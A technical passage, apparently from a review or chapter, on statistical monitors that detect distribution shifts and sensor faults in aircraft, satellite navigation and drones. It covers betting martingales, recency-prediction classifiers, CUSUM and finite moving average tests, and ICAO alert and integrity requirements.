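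As with that threshold, the guarantee does not require exchangeable readings. A miss is a step in which the true margin falls outside the interval. With a target miss rate of 5 per cent and an adjustment rate of 0.01, the formula guarantees that the actual miss rate is within one percentage point of the target after 9,600 steps, or 16 minutes at ten steps a second. But it does not limit the detection delay or the number of false alarms, and the misses may all occur in the same dangerous minute.

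To keep the conformal guarantee, an engineer must use readings that are close to exchangeable in the test. Taking one frame from each drive, as Luo and colleagues did with taxi runs, would come much closer to this than using every frame, provided that the stored drives represent normal operation. Detecting a shift would then take several drives.

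## Detecting gradual shifts across aircraft taxi runs

Luo and colleagues designed their monitor for conditions that change gradually from one run to the next, such as an ageing camera or fading evening light. They tested it mainly on simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The monitor trains a small neural network to tell new images from old ones, instead of ranking images by a fixed score. It raises an alarm when the network succeeds too often.

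### Guessing which image is newer

Before deployment, the engineer divides the recorded images into three sets: older images, more recent images, and a random sample held back for later. The network is a classifier that learns to pick the more recent image from a shuffled pair of one older and one more recent image. Nobody needs to label the images by hand, because the labels come from the recording order.

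After each new taxi run, the monitor pairs a random image from that run with a random held-back image, and the classifier predicts which is newer. The monitor then adds the new image to the more recent set and trains the classifier a little further, which takes less than two seconds on a laptop. This training lets the classifier learn signs of a shift that were absent from the old recordings.

If nothing has changed, the runs are exchangeable, so either image in a pair is equally likely to be the newer one, whatever the two images show. Any classifier that tries to pick the newer image will then be right half the time, including one that always picks the darker image. When evening images start to arrive, the darker image is usually the newer one, so that classifier will be right more than half the time.

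A martingale turns these successes into evidence. After *n* runs with *S_n* right guesses, its value is

*M_n* = exp(*S_n*) / ((1 + e)/2)^*n*.

A right guess multiplies the value by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The two factors average 1, so the bet is fair when each guess is equally likely to be right or wrong. By Ville's inequality, an alarm threshold of 100 then keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 per cent.

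This is why the monitor takes only one image per run. If it used all 30 or so, a single run in odd light could produce 30 right guesses and multiply the value by about 89,000, even though those guesses would be evidence of only one unusual run.

A success rate of one half is also not enough to guarantee the 1 per cent limit. The proof by Luo and colleagues allows the guesses to depend on one another, as long as they are exchangeable and each is right half the time. But if the guesses were either all right or all wrong, with equal probability, each would still be right half the time, and half of all monitors would raise a false alarm at run 13.

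The actual monitor has a mild form of this problem because it reuses the held-back images. If they happen to be slightly brighter than normal, a classifier that picks the darker image will be right slightly too often for as long as the monitor runs. The main experiment held back 213 images. For a fixed classifier that ranks images by a single score, chance differences in a set of that size would typically move the success rate to 48 or 52 per cent. At 52 per cent, the limit on false alarms rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent.

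Using each held-back image only once would solve this. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) instead reuses the images and corrects the betting odds. The *n* held-back scores divide the scale into *n* + 1 gaps. If *N* of the first *t* − 1 new scores fell into a particular gap, the next one falls there with probability (1 + *N*)/(*n* + *t*) when nothing has changed. Betting at these odds keeps the limit on false alarms exact. The method needs a score chosen in advance, so it does not directly apply to a classifier that keeps learning.

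### How many runs an alarm takes

Twelve right guesses in a row bring the martingale to about 95, just short of the threshold, so an alarm needs at least 13 runs. With a less accurate classifier, the logarithm of the value changes by the accuracy minus 0.62 per run on average. The value therefore tends to grow only if more than about 62 per cent of guesses are right. Dividing the logarithm of the threshold by this growth gives the approximate number of runs to an alarm:

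| Accuracy after the shift | Threshold 100 | Threshold 10,000 | Threshold 100, after 100 quiet runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 | 25 | 44 |
| 90% | 16 | 33 | 59 |
| 80% | 26 | 51 | 92 |
| 70% | 58 | 115 | 208 |
| 65% | 154 | 308 | 556 |

The minimum of 13 runs comes from the size of the bet. A gambler who staked everything each time would reach 128 after seven right guesses, but a single wrong guess would end the test. Six right guesses in a row happen by luck once in 64 attempts, or about 1.6 per cent of the time, so no test that uses only these guesses can raise an alarm within six runs and keep false alarms to 1 per cent.

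The 62 per cent barrier also comes from the bet, and it could matter in ordinary service. Suppose an aircraft taxis six times a day and only the last run, at dusk, looks different from the stored images. A classifier that is always right about the dusk run and guesses at random on the other five has an accuracy of 58 per cent, so the martingale tends to shrink. *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2023) adjusts the bet to the classifier's record so far, and its test eventually raises an alarm at any lasting accuracy above one half. At 58 per cent, though, even the best constant bet needs about 330 runs, or eight weeks, to raise an alarm.

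The last column of the table shows the effect of a late change. The value typically falls to about six millionths during 100 quiet runs, and the classifier has to make up that loss before the monitor can raise an alarm. Restarting the bets at every run avoids this, but a threshold of 100 then guarantees an MTFA of only 100 runs, or 17 days at six runs a day. A threshold of 10,000 guarantees about four and a half years. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a restarted monitor of this kind, with a classifier that keeps learning, and tested it on bird photographs, restaurant reviews and clinical notes.

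### From day to night on a simulated runway

For the main experiment, Luo and colleagues recorded 1,000 taxi runs in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They trained the monitor on the 639 runs between 8 am and 5 pm, then gave it the other 361, between 5 pm and 10 pm, in time order. For comparison, they ran two conformal martingales that score an image by its distance from the nearest stored image. One compares raw images, and the other compares features extracted by a pre-trained network. They used a threshold of 100 for all three monitors and ran 100 trials of each.

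| Monitor | Mean runs to alarm | Missed shifts | Mean time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.45 | 0% | 5:12 pm |
| Conformal, network features | 37.44 | 1% | 5:30 pm |
| Conformal, raw images | 161.18 | 34% | 7:25 pm |

In a separate simulation, an aircraft steered by a vision network trained on morning images consistently failed to stay on the runway after about 6:20 pm. On average, the first two monitors raised their alarms 68 and 50 minutes before that time, and the third raised its alarm 65 minutes after it. A mean of 14.45, close to the minimum of 13, implies that about 96 per cent of the classifier's guesses were correct. With other network designs and training settings, the mean ranged from 13.4 to 17.1.

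The mean of 161.18 runs is hard to interpret because 34 trials had no alarm. In their tests on standard image collections, Luo and colleagues averaged only over trials with an alarm, which makes a monitor that often misses look faster than it is. They do not say whether they did the same for the taxi runs. If they did, counting each miss as the full 361 runs would raise the mean to about 229. If the mean already includes misses at 361 runs, the 66 trials with an alarm averaged only 58. The first reading seems more likely, since it matches their other tests and this monitor raises an alarm at run 143 in their example plot. Recency prediction is fastest on either reading, but its reported elevenfold advantage could be anywhere from fourfold to sixteenfold.

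The clock times also depend on how the simulation spaced its runs. With 361 runs in five hours, an aircraft taxis every 50 seconds, so an alarm at 5:12 pm assumes a busy fleet sharing one monitor. The shift also begins with the first monitored run, which favors the test because its statistic has not yet fallen during normal operation. After 100 normal daytime runs, even with a perfect classifier, the test would have needed 44 evening runs to raise an alarm, at about 5:37 pm, which would still have been in time.

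In a second experiment with a slightly tilted camera, the monitor detected the shift in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 runs. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials with the camera at its normal angle.

Luo and colleagues checked false alarms more thoroughly in 300 trials, each with 200 training runs and 200 test runs from the same simulated mornings. Two trials had a false alarm, one at run 44 and one at run 57. By the formula, the classifier must have guessed right on 32 of the first 44 runs in one trial and 40 of the first 57 in the other. The observed rate is 0.67 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.08 to 2.4 per cent, so the result is consistent with the 1 per cent limit but also with a true rate more than twice that limit. The interval also assumes independent trials, but all 300 drew on the same 1,000 simulated runs. The length of the trials is less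 of a concern, because without a shift the martingale shrinks so quickly that few false alarms would come after run 200.

A learned classifier can be slower than a conformal test. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, recency prediction with a learned classifier took 316 images to detect JPEG compression, while the conformal test with network features took 36. The compression is hard to see in such small images, and the pre-trained features were probably already sensitive to it, whereas the classifier had to learn the difference during the test. On wine data with only eleven measurements per wine, recency prediction was modestly faster, taking 16.4 readings compared with 22.1 for the conformal test.

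Luo and colleagues also tested the monitor on a real robot, a free-flyer that imitates a spacecraft by floating almost without friction on a granite table. The robot used a camera to steer towards a docking target. After each episode they stuck another white strip over the target to mimic paint chipped by repeated docking. The monitor raised an alarm at episode 21, after 18 right guesses and 3 wrong ones, and the robot first failed to reach the target at episode 30. Neither conformal test raised an alarm before the failure. This was a single sequence, so it shows that a useful warning is possible but not how often to expect one.

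### Finding the cause with several monitors

A mechanic cannot tell from an image alarm alone what to repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run several recency tests side by side on different parts of the system. One test compares camera images, and another compares the outputs, which are the aircraft's estimated distance from the centreline and its heading error. The researchers expected a failing camera to change the images but not the distribution of the outputs. They expected a new airport to change both, because its runway looks different and has a different width.

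The first experiment either degraded the images gradually or moved the aircraft to Kennedy airport in New York. The degradation is called Gaussian noise, although its settings are those of a blur. Over 100 trials, the recency tests detected the degraded camera after 14.92 runs on average, compared with 38.10 for conformal tests. They detected the new airport after 21.73 runs, compared with 62.80. Without intervention, the aircraft would have left the runway after about 105 runs with the degraded camera and 85 at the new airport, so there was plenty of time for a repair. The airport case is somewhat artificial, since an operator knows where its aircraft are, but an unannounced change to a familiar runway could have a similar effect.

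A further experiment added a monitor for image brightness and measured how soon each monitor responded to each change:

| Change | Image monitor | Output monitor | Brightness monitor | Matching monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 15.5 runs | 26.2 runs | no alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 runs | 16.4 runs | no alarm | 100% |
| Images half as bright | 23.0 runs | 28.8 runs | 17.7 runs | 89% |

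Contrary to the original expectation, the output monitor also reacted to the degraded camera, because poor images eventually change the network's estimates. The diagnosis therefore depends on which monitor raises the first alarm. When the images became darker, the image monitor raised the first alarm in 11 per cent of trials, which would have led a mechanic to replace a working camera.

Hindy and colleagues measured the effect of such a mistake on the mean squared error of the aircraft's position and heading estimates. Before any change, the error was 0.17.

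| Response | Degraded camera | New airport |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.885 | 0.771 |
| Retrain on all data equally | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Repair meant for the other cause | 0.428 | 0.759 |
| Correct repair | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The correct repair was to replace the sensor when the camera had degraded, and to retrain with more weight on recent images when the airport was new. Replacing the camera at a new airport achieved almost nothing. Retraining roughly halved the error with a degraded camera, so a repair based on a wrong diagnosis can still help.

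They also compared the monitors with scheduled maintenance over 1,000 simulated runs, with a new shift every 100 runs on average. An aircraft crashed if nobody dealt with the shift within 45 runs. There were 5.6 crashes on average when all repairs were done every 100 runs, and 3.8 when they were done every 50. There were none with the monitors, although the 50-run schedule kept the average error slightly lower. However, after 100 quiet runs an ordinary martingale needs 44 more runs even if every guess is right, which leaves almost no margin before the crash. The monitors in this simulation presumably restarted often. If so, the 1 per cent limit applies to each restart, not to all 1,000 runs.

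The false-alarm limit also applies to each monitor separately. With three monitors at 1 per cent each, the probability that at least one ever raises a false alarm is at most 3 per cent, however the monitors depend on one another. It would be 2.97 per cent if they were independent, and lower if they tended to raise false alarms together. Hindy and colleagues leave combining correlated monitors to future work.

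The simplest correction is to raise each threshold from 100 to 300, which restores the overall limit of 1 per cent and lengthens the shortest possible delay from 13 runs to 16. Another option, which Kuang and Xia use in their own tests, is to average the martingales and raise an alarm when the average reaches 100. An average of fair bets is also fair, provided each bet stays fair given the past results of all the monitors. A single martingale still has to reach 300 if the others are near zero, but the alarm comes sooner if several rise together. The largest martingale is then a clue to the cause.

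False alarms add up in much the same way for monitors that check single images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three such monitors in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, using a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude, the second the general appearance of the image, and the third the network's internal values. Separately, they wrongly rejected 15.9, 15.0 and 6.6 per cent of all images. Together they rejected 31.1 per cent, less than the sum because some rejections overlapped, and caught only about half of the network's errors. The researchers concluded that the system would be available too rarely for safety-critical use.

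### Maintenance and retraining instead of rescue

Luo and colleagues say their method applies only to tasks that repeat in separate episodes and is mostly useful when conditions change slowly relative to the number of aircraft supplying runs. They intend the alarm to inform later deployments, for example by prompting a manufacturer to retrain the network. They give no guarantee on detection delay, since some shifts are too small for any test to detect quickly.

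The camera experiment illustrates the second limit. The steering network consistently failed with the tilted camera, so a real aircraft would probably have left the runway long before the average alarm at run 22. The simulated aircraft completed its runs because it steered by its true position while the camera only recorded. This was a sensible way to ensure that the monitor reacted to the camera and not to an aircraft already off course, but it also meant that the shift could do no harm during the average of 21.8 runs before the alarm. A single aircraft making six runs a day would take almost four days to complete that many.

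Protection within a run requires a check on individual images. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts one from satellite navigation for aircraft on approach. A network locates the four corners of the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The check finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the corners, and rejects the image if the remaining mismatch is too large for the estimated uncertainty. Engineers can set the limit by choosing a false-alarm probability per image. When the researchers moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the faulty cases were clearly distinguishable from normal ones. The check becomes less sensitive as the errors at the corners become more correlated, and it fails completely if the corner locations all shift in a way that fits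 another aircraft position.

Another landing study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), describes a monitor that checks a network's internal features to see whether it has found enough that are relevant to the task, such as runway edges. According to the study, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA calls for monitoring a model's inputs, outputs and internal representation of the situation. On an artificial dataset, the monitor ranked a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one 96 per cent of the time. It judges one image at a time, but an engineer could feed its scores into a test across flights. Hindy and colleagues likewise allow for monitors on intermediate results.

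A maintenance team would also have to decide which changes should raise an alarm. In the simulations without a shift, the weather varied at random from run to run, but real runs on consecutive days often share the same weather. Suppose 70 per cent of the held-back images are dry and a rainy week begins. Once the classifier has learned to pick the wet image as the new one, it is right whenever the held-back image is dry and half the time otherwise, so its accuracy is 85 per cent. A newly started monitor raises an alarm after about 20 such runs, although rain is a normal part of the year. Sampling the held-back images from the same season would reduce these alarms. Comparing rainy runs only with stored rainy runs would do so more directly, but the operator would need enough recordings of each kind of weather.

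## Detecting faults in aircraft sensors and satellite navigation

A fault in an airspeed sensor or a navigation satellite can endanger an aircraft within seconds, so monitors for these faults take readings throughout the flight, at least once a second. A monitor that takes one reading per taxi run would be too slow. For scores, engineers use residuals, the differences between a sensor's reading and the value expected from other sensors or a model of the aircraft. Raw measurements would make poor scores because speed and position change constantly in normal flight. Residuals average about zero while everything works, so a lasting shift in them suggests a fault.

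### Comparing redundant sensors

The simplest residual is the difference between two sensors that measure the same thing. *Advanced RAIM*, a textbook chapter on satellite navigation, gives an example with two measurements of one position coordinate, y₁ and y₂. Each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The residual is

t = (y₂ − y₁)/√2.

The true position cancels out, so without a fault t follows the standard normal distribution wherever the aircraft is. If the measurements are 0 and 10, the best estimate of the position is their average, 5, but t is about 7. Without a fault, t would be that far from zero less than once in a hundred billion readings, so at least one measurement is almost certainly wrong. A third sensor would help to identify the faulty one.

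In receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a receiver checks the satellite signals against one another. The receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and clock error, and any further satellites provide a check. The method in the chapter calculates the position once with all satellites and again without those that a particular fault would affect. It raises an alarm if the two positions are too far apart.

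These comparisons fail when several sensors go wrong in the same way. If both measurements in the example were 10 units too high, t would still be near zero. According to the chapter, GLONASS, the Russian satellite navigation system, has twice had faults that affected many satellites at once. In one case the operators changed the clock reference satellite by satellite, so for a time some satellites used the old reference and the rest the new one.

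### An airspeed fault, step by step

A model can replace the second sensor. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which predicts the next measurement and subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement to get the residual. It then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the residual. If the filter's model of the aircraft and the noise is right, the residuals in normal flight average zero and are independent, so a CUSUM test can run on them directly. A fault may push a residual up or down, so each direction needs its own CUSUM. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) used such pairs for engine faults and tuned them on fault-free data. The pairs improved the detection of faults too small to stand out in single readings.

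In an invented example, an aircraft flies at a steady 150 knots, its filter corrects the estimate by a tenth of each residual, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 2 knots. The airspeed sensor then starts to read 5 knots too high. The table shows average values. The last column gives the running total of the expected log-likelihood ratio, which for each reading is half the square of the residual in standard deviations.

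| Reading after the fault | Sensor | Filter's prediction | Residual | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 150.0 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 155 | 150.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 155 | 151.0 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 155 | 151.7 | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| 9 | 155 | 152.8 | 2.2 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 155 | 154.3 | 0.7 | 16.2 |

The residual fades because the filter's estimate gradually moves toward the wrong measurement. The total evidence therefore averages at most 16.4, however long the monitor runs. For an MTFA of one million readings, the usual threshold is 13.8, which a test designed for this pattern reaches at about the ninth reading. A fault of 4 knots would yield only 10.5 in total, so the test would detect it only if noise raised the total above the threshold. An ordinary CUSUM designed for a constant shift of 5 knots also does badly. Its sum peaks at about 10.7 after seven readings and then falls, because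 the fading residuals count as evidence against a fault.

Willsky and Jones (1976), in *A generalized likelihood ratio approach to the detection and estimation of jumps*, developed a test for this kind of problem. They considered systems in which a state variable jumps by an unknown amount at an unknown time, and combined a Kalman filter with a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test. A sensor fault fits this description if the engineer treats the sensor's bias as a state variable that is normally zero. A jump in the bias then leaves a predictable pattern in the later residuals. Let *g*₀, *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on be that pattern for a jump of size 1, which in the example is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. For each possible starting time, the test calculates

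(sum of *g*ᵢ × *r*ᵢ)² / (2 × sum of *g*ᵢ²),

where *r*ᵢ is the residual in standard deviations *i* readings after the start. It raises an alarm when the largest of these values passes the threshold. The filter can then use the estimated start and size of the fault to correct its own estimate.

*Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) discusses how not knowing when a fault began affects the complexity of the algorithm. In the example, a window of 20 readings is enough because it contains more than 98 per cent of the evidence.

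An engineer can also prevent the fading by predicting airspeed only from other instruments. The residual then stays at 5 knots for as long as the fault lasts, but the prediction will probably be noisier. If the standard deviation rises from 2 knots to 5, the monitor takes about 28 readings to reach the threshold instead of nine, but it can detect a smaller fault by waiting longer.

Wind makes such predictions difficult, because airspeed depends on the motion of both the air and the aircraft. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) tested two methods on a simulated aircraft with three airspeed sensors. Two of these sensors had biases of 5 and 7 knots, so a majority vote might have rejected the healthy third sensor. The simulation also included two faulty sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Each method used the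 lowest threshold that gave no false alarms in fault-free simulations with the strongest and fastest-changing wind considered. A sensor counted as faulty once its score passed the threshold at three of the last ten time steps.

One method identified both faulty airspeed sensors in less than 0.2 seconds, while the other also raised false alarms on the healthy sensor. The second result shows that a threshold set to give no false alarms in a fault-free simulation can still raise them on a healthy sensor when other sensors have failed.

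### What civil aviation requires

Civil aviation limits both late alarms and false alarms. The international rules come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. ICAO's *Annex 10* (2018) defines an alert limit, which is the largest position error allowed without an alert, and a time to alert. The time to alert is the longest permitted time from the moment the navigation system goes out of tolerance until the equipment gives the alert. Both become stricter as the aircraft approaches the ground:

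| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, over oceans or in sparse traffic | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes |
| Near an airport | 1.85 km | none | 15 seconds |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds |

A Category I approach guides the aircraft down to about 60 metres above the ground, where the pilot must see the runway or break off the landing. Its requirements correspond to the measures of change detection as follows:

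| Requirement | Category I figure | Counterpart in change detection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to alert | 6 seconds | Longest acceptable detection delay |
| Integrity risk | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach | Probability that a fault occurs and the alarm is late or missing |
| Continuity risk | 8 × 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds | Upper limit on the false-alarm probability in a 15-second window |
| Alert limits | 40 m horizontally, 10 to 35 m vertically | Smallest error that the monitor must detect in time |

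These figures include a November 2020 amendment. SLCAA's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024), Sierra Leone's national rules, repeats them. However, *ICAO Annex 10 Volume I GNSS/SBAS*, a set of online notes, lists a newer edition of the annex from July 2023, which a designer would need to check.

The six-second time to alert starts when the position error reaches the alert limit, not when the fault begins. If a satellite's clock begins to drift, the error may take minutes to reach that limit, so the monitor has extra time to detect the fault. With a sudden large fault, it has only the six seconds.

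Integrity risk also combines two probabilities that change detection usually treats separately: the probability that a dangerous fault occurs and the probability that the monitor fails to warn of it in time. If a fault occurs in one approach out of 4,000, the monitor can miss its deadline in at most 8 of 10,000 such cases to keep the risk within 2 × 10⁻⁷ (1/4,000 × 8/10,000). If the fault were ten times rarer, the monitor could miss its deadline in 80 of 10,000 cases. *Advanced RAIM* performs this calculation for each kind of fault and adds up the results, so a claim about integrity depends on accurate estimates of how often satellites fail.

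### Why an average delay is not enough

ICAO applies the continuity limit to the average risk over time, so it converts directly to an MTFA. If false alarms accounted for all of the allowed risk, the MTFA would be 15 seconds divided by 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 1,875,000 seconds or about 521 hours. For an approach lasting 150 seconds, the risk of a false alarm would be about 1 in 12,500. An airport with 500 such approaches a day would have a false alarm about every 25 days.

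The limit covers every cause of lost guidance, including transmitter failures, so in practice only part of it is available for the monitor's false alarms. *Advanced RAIM* mentions a design that allotted half of the limit to the software in the aircraft, which raises the required MTFA to about 1,042 hours.

At one reading per second, an MTFA of 521 hours is 1.875 million readings, and the natural logarithm of that number is 14.4. For a CUSUM test to detect a fault in six readings on average, the logarithmic law requires a KL divergence of 14.4/6, or 2.4 per reading. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, this corresponds to a shift in their mean of about 2.2 standard deviations. Halving the allowed false-alarm rate raises the required shift only to 2.25.

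But the requirement limits the probability of a late alarm, and when the delay averages six readings, many delays are longer. With a shift of 2.2 standard deviations, CUSUM would still miss the six-second deadline in roughly a third of cases. At that rate, the monitor would meet the integrity limit only if the fault occurred in fewer than about 6 of every 10 million approaches. Where faults are more common, it could meet the limit only for larger shifts.

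### Tests built for a deadline

Nikiforov (2024), in *Reliable detection of transient change*, counts any alarm after the time to alert as a missed detection, even if the fault continues. The aim is to minimise the probability of a late alarm while limiting the probability of a false alarm in a fixed period. The same mathematics applies to short-lived changes, since an alarm after the change has ended is also too late.

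CUSUM minimises the worst-case average delay, so it may not be the best test for detecting a fault before a deadline. In *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile of Finite Duration*, Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov (2017) optimised a CUSUM-type test for a deadline and obtained a finite moving average (FMA) test. For a deadline of *m* readings, the FMA test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the latest *m* readings and raises an alarm when the sum *S* reaches a threshold *h*.

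CUSUM raises an alarm when the evidence is strong enough over any number of recent readings. If a fault must be detected within six readings, an alarm after two is worth no more than one on the sixth, and evidence that needs ten readings to build up arrives too late. Normal readings can still cause false alarms over these shorter and longer stretches, so CUSUM needs a higher threshold than it would if only stretches of six readings counted.

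Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection*, give two bounds that make the FMA test easy to design. If P∞ refers to normal readings and P₁ to readings after the change, then

probability of a false alarm in *M* readings ≤ 1 − P∞(*S* < *h*)^*M*,

probability of a late alarm ≤ P₁(*S* < *h*).

For a shift in the mean of normal readings, the test compares the average of the last six readings with a limit. The Category I continuity figure allows a false-alarm probability of about 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per reading. The average of six independent readings has a standard deviation 0.41 times that of a single reading, so the limit must be about 2.0 single-reading standard deviations. After a shift of 3.3 standard deviations, the average of six changed readings falls below the limit in about 8 of 10,000 cases. The smallest fault that the monitor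 can reliably detect is therefore 3.3 standard deviations, which is 50% larger than the 2.2 estimated from the average delay.

With the same shift and MTFA, a CUSUM designed for a shift of 3.3 standard deviations would be late in roughly 0.6 per cent of cases, about seven times as often as the FMA test. A CUSUM designed for about 2 standard deviations would be late in only about 0.15 per cent, because it gives more weight to longer stretches of evidence. Tuning CUSUM for the deadline instead of the expected shift therefore removes much of the FMA test's advantage.

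*Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection* (Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues, 2022) works through a similar example for satellite navigation. It uses the same six-second limit but allows only a quarter as many false alarms, and takes 8 in 10,000 as a typical limit on late alarms. The FMA test met both limits for shifts of at least 3.4 standard deviations. A simpler test, which divides the readings into separate blocks and makes one decision per block, needed a shift of 4.7 standard deviations. Its best block length was three readings, half the deadline, because a complete block must fit before the deadline even when a fault begins in the middle of the previous one.

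The difference matters because the smallest detectable fault determines which alert limit a system can support. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 metre and an error of 1 metre in one satellite's distance changes the calculated height by 3 metres. The FMA test can then guarantee timely alarms for height errors of at least about 10 metres, and the block test only for errors of at least about 14 metres. ICAO's strictest vertical alert limit for a Category I approach is 10 metres. Block tests are still useful where data arrive in blocks, or where the set of measurements keeps changing because buildings hide satellites from a car or train.

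The 2017 study considered receivers on the ground, where signals that bounce off buildings can cause large position errors. In a million simulated runs with a six-second deadline, the FMA test had fewer late alarms than CUSUM, a CUSUM limited to the last six readings, or the single-reading rule. Its guarantees were also tighter, by a factor of between about 3 and 100. A navigation monitor must declare itself unavailable when its guaranteed performance doesn't meet the integrity limit, so a loose guarantee may make it unavailable even when it would have detected the fault in time. However, one of the study's examples allows a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm every minute, which is thousands of times more than Category I permits.

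It is still not known whether the FMA test is optimal, except when the deadline is a single reading, where the single-reading rule is optimal (Egea-Roca and colleagues, 2022). Other work extends the test to faults that change over time. If an error grows steadily over six readings, for example, the log-likelihood ratio gives later readings more weight, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 11 per cent over a plain average. *Sequential Detection of an Arbitrary Transient Change Profile by the FMA Test* gives a new bound on false alarms for patterns that may change sign, and *Sequential detection of an unknown transient change profile* (Nikiforov, 2025) covers patterns that the engineer does not know in advance.

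All the calculations above assume independent readings. This assumption can easily fail in satellite navigation because receivers often smooth their distance measurements, so errors one second apart can be nearly the same. In the extreme case, the average of six readings is no more accurate than one, and the smallest reliably detectable fault rises from 3.3 to between 7 and 8 standard deviations. Memory then helps the monitor little within six seconds. *Advanced RAIM* defines its integrity and false-alarm limits for one moment at a time, as in the single-reading rule, although its equations also allow measurements from several time steps.

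### Experiments on small uncrewed aircraft

Real flights involve effects that these calculations leave out, such as vibration, manoeuvres and errors in the aircraft model. Researchers can deliberately cause faults on small drones because a crash costs little. In *Fast Fault Detection on a Quadrotor using Onboard Sensors* (2021), a four-rotor drone lost a propeller in flight. A Kalman filter estimated how much thrust each rotor produced relative to its command, and the monitor raised an alarm when a rotor lost effectiveness.

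In 26 flights with a lost propeller, the monitor detected every failure and raised no false alarms. The 95 per cent range for the detection delay was 28 to 132 milliseconds. The monitor can react this quickly because a rotor without a propeller loses all its thrust at once, which is a very large shift. A drone with only four rotors needs fast detection because it must change its control method quickly to avoid tumbling. Each update took 18 microseconds on the drone's own processor, so computing time was negligible.

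The false-alarm result is much weaker evidence. Even if each flight had lasted half an hour, the 26 flights would total only 13 hours, and no false alarms in 13 hours is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an MTFA of little more than four hours. The study also compared several settings on the same 26 flights, so new flights might give somewhat worse results. Ground contact was already known to cause false alarms, because the rotors of a drone touching the ground no longer move it as the model predicts, and the monitor registers this as rotor failure. The monitor therefore starts only once the thrust has passed a certain level.

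A damaged blade is harder to detect because the drone keeps flying. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) used 18 flights, 12 with a fault and 6 without, and tested each flight with a monitor trained on the others. Page's CUSUM detected all 12 faults after an average of 15.8 readings, or about 21 seconds, but it also raised a false alarm on all 6 flights without a fault.

The study concludes that cumulative tests need a way to reset. Page's test already resets its sum to zero whenever it turns negative, so a poor model of normal flight is a more likely cause of the false alarms. If the readings from a new healthy flight look slightly more like those from the faulty flights than those from the other healthy ones, the sum drifts upward and eventually reaches any threshold. Five healthy flights may be too few to show how much normal vibration varies from flight to flight.

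A second method smoothed the likelihood ratios and declared a fault if more than half of a flight's readings indicated one. It correctly classified all 12 faulty flights and 5 of the 6 healthy ones. The false alarm came from a healthy flight with unusually strong vibration between 80 and 150 hertz. Because the method uses readings from the whole flight, it can prompt a blade inspection after landing but doesn't provide the 21-second warning that CUSUM gave. The rates are also very uncertain because there were so few flights. One false alarm in six healthy flights is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.4 to 64 per cent, and detecting all 12 faults is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74 per cent.

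Manoeuvres cause a similar problem for monitors that detect navigation attacks, in which someone feeds false position data to a drone. *QUADFormer* (2024) describes earlier work that ran CUSUM on Kalman-filter residuals, and reports that this method gives false alarms when a drone manoeuvres sharply. A sharp turn can push the residuals away from zero if the filter's model fits level flight better than turns. An engineer could improve the model or use a separate baseline for turns, as Mode-Aware CUSUM does for different kinds of traffic.

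None of these experiments comes near the false-alarm limits of civil aviation. An operator would need about 1,560 hours of fault-free flight without an alarm to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a monitor has an MTFA of at least 521 hours.

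## Measuring the trade-off and setting the alarm threshold

Hundreds of hours without an alarm show only that false alarms are rare at one threshold. To choose a threshold, an engineer needs to know how both the mean time to false alarm (MTFA) and the detection delay change as the threshold rises. The usual procedure is:

1. Run the monitor on data without a change and record when it first raises an alarm at each threshold. This gives the MTFA.
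2. Insert a change at a known time step in further runs and record the delay.
3. Plot the average delay against the logarithm of the MTFA, with one point per threshold.
4. Compare monitors at the same MTFA.

The data can come from a simulator or from recorded drives played back in their original order. One set of runs is enough to test every threshold, because the threshold doesn't affect the CUSUM statistic before the alarm. The engineer lets the statistic keep running and records when it first passes 5, 6, 7 and so on. The final measurements should use drives that were not used to fit the monitor or choose its threshold.

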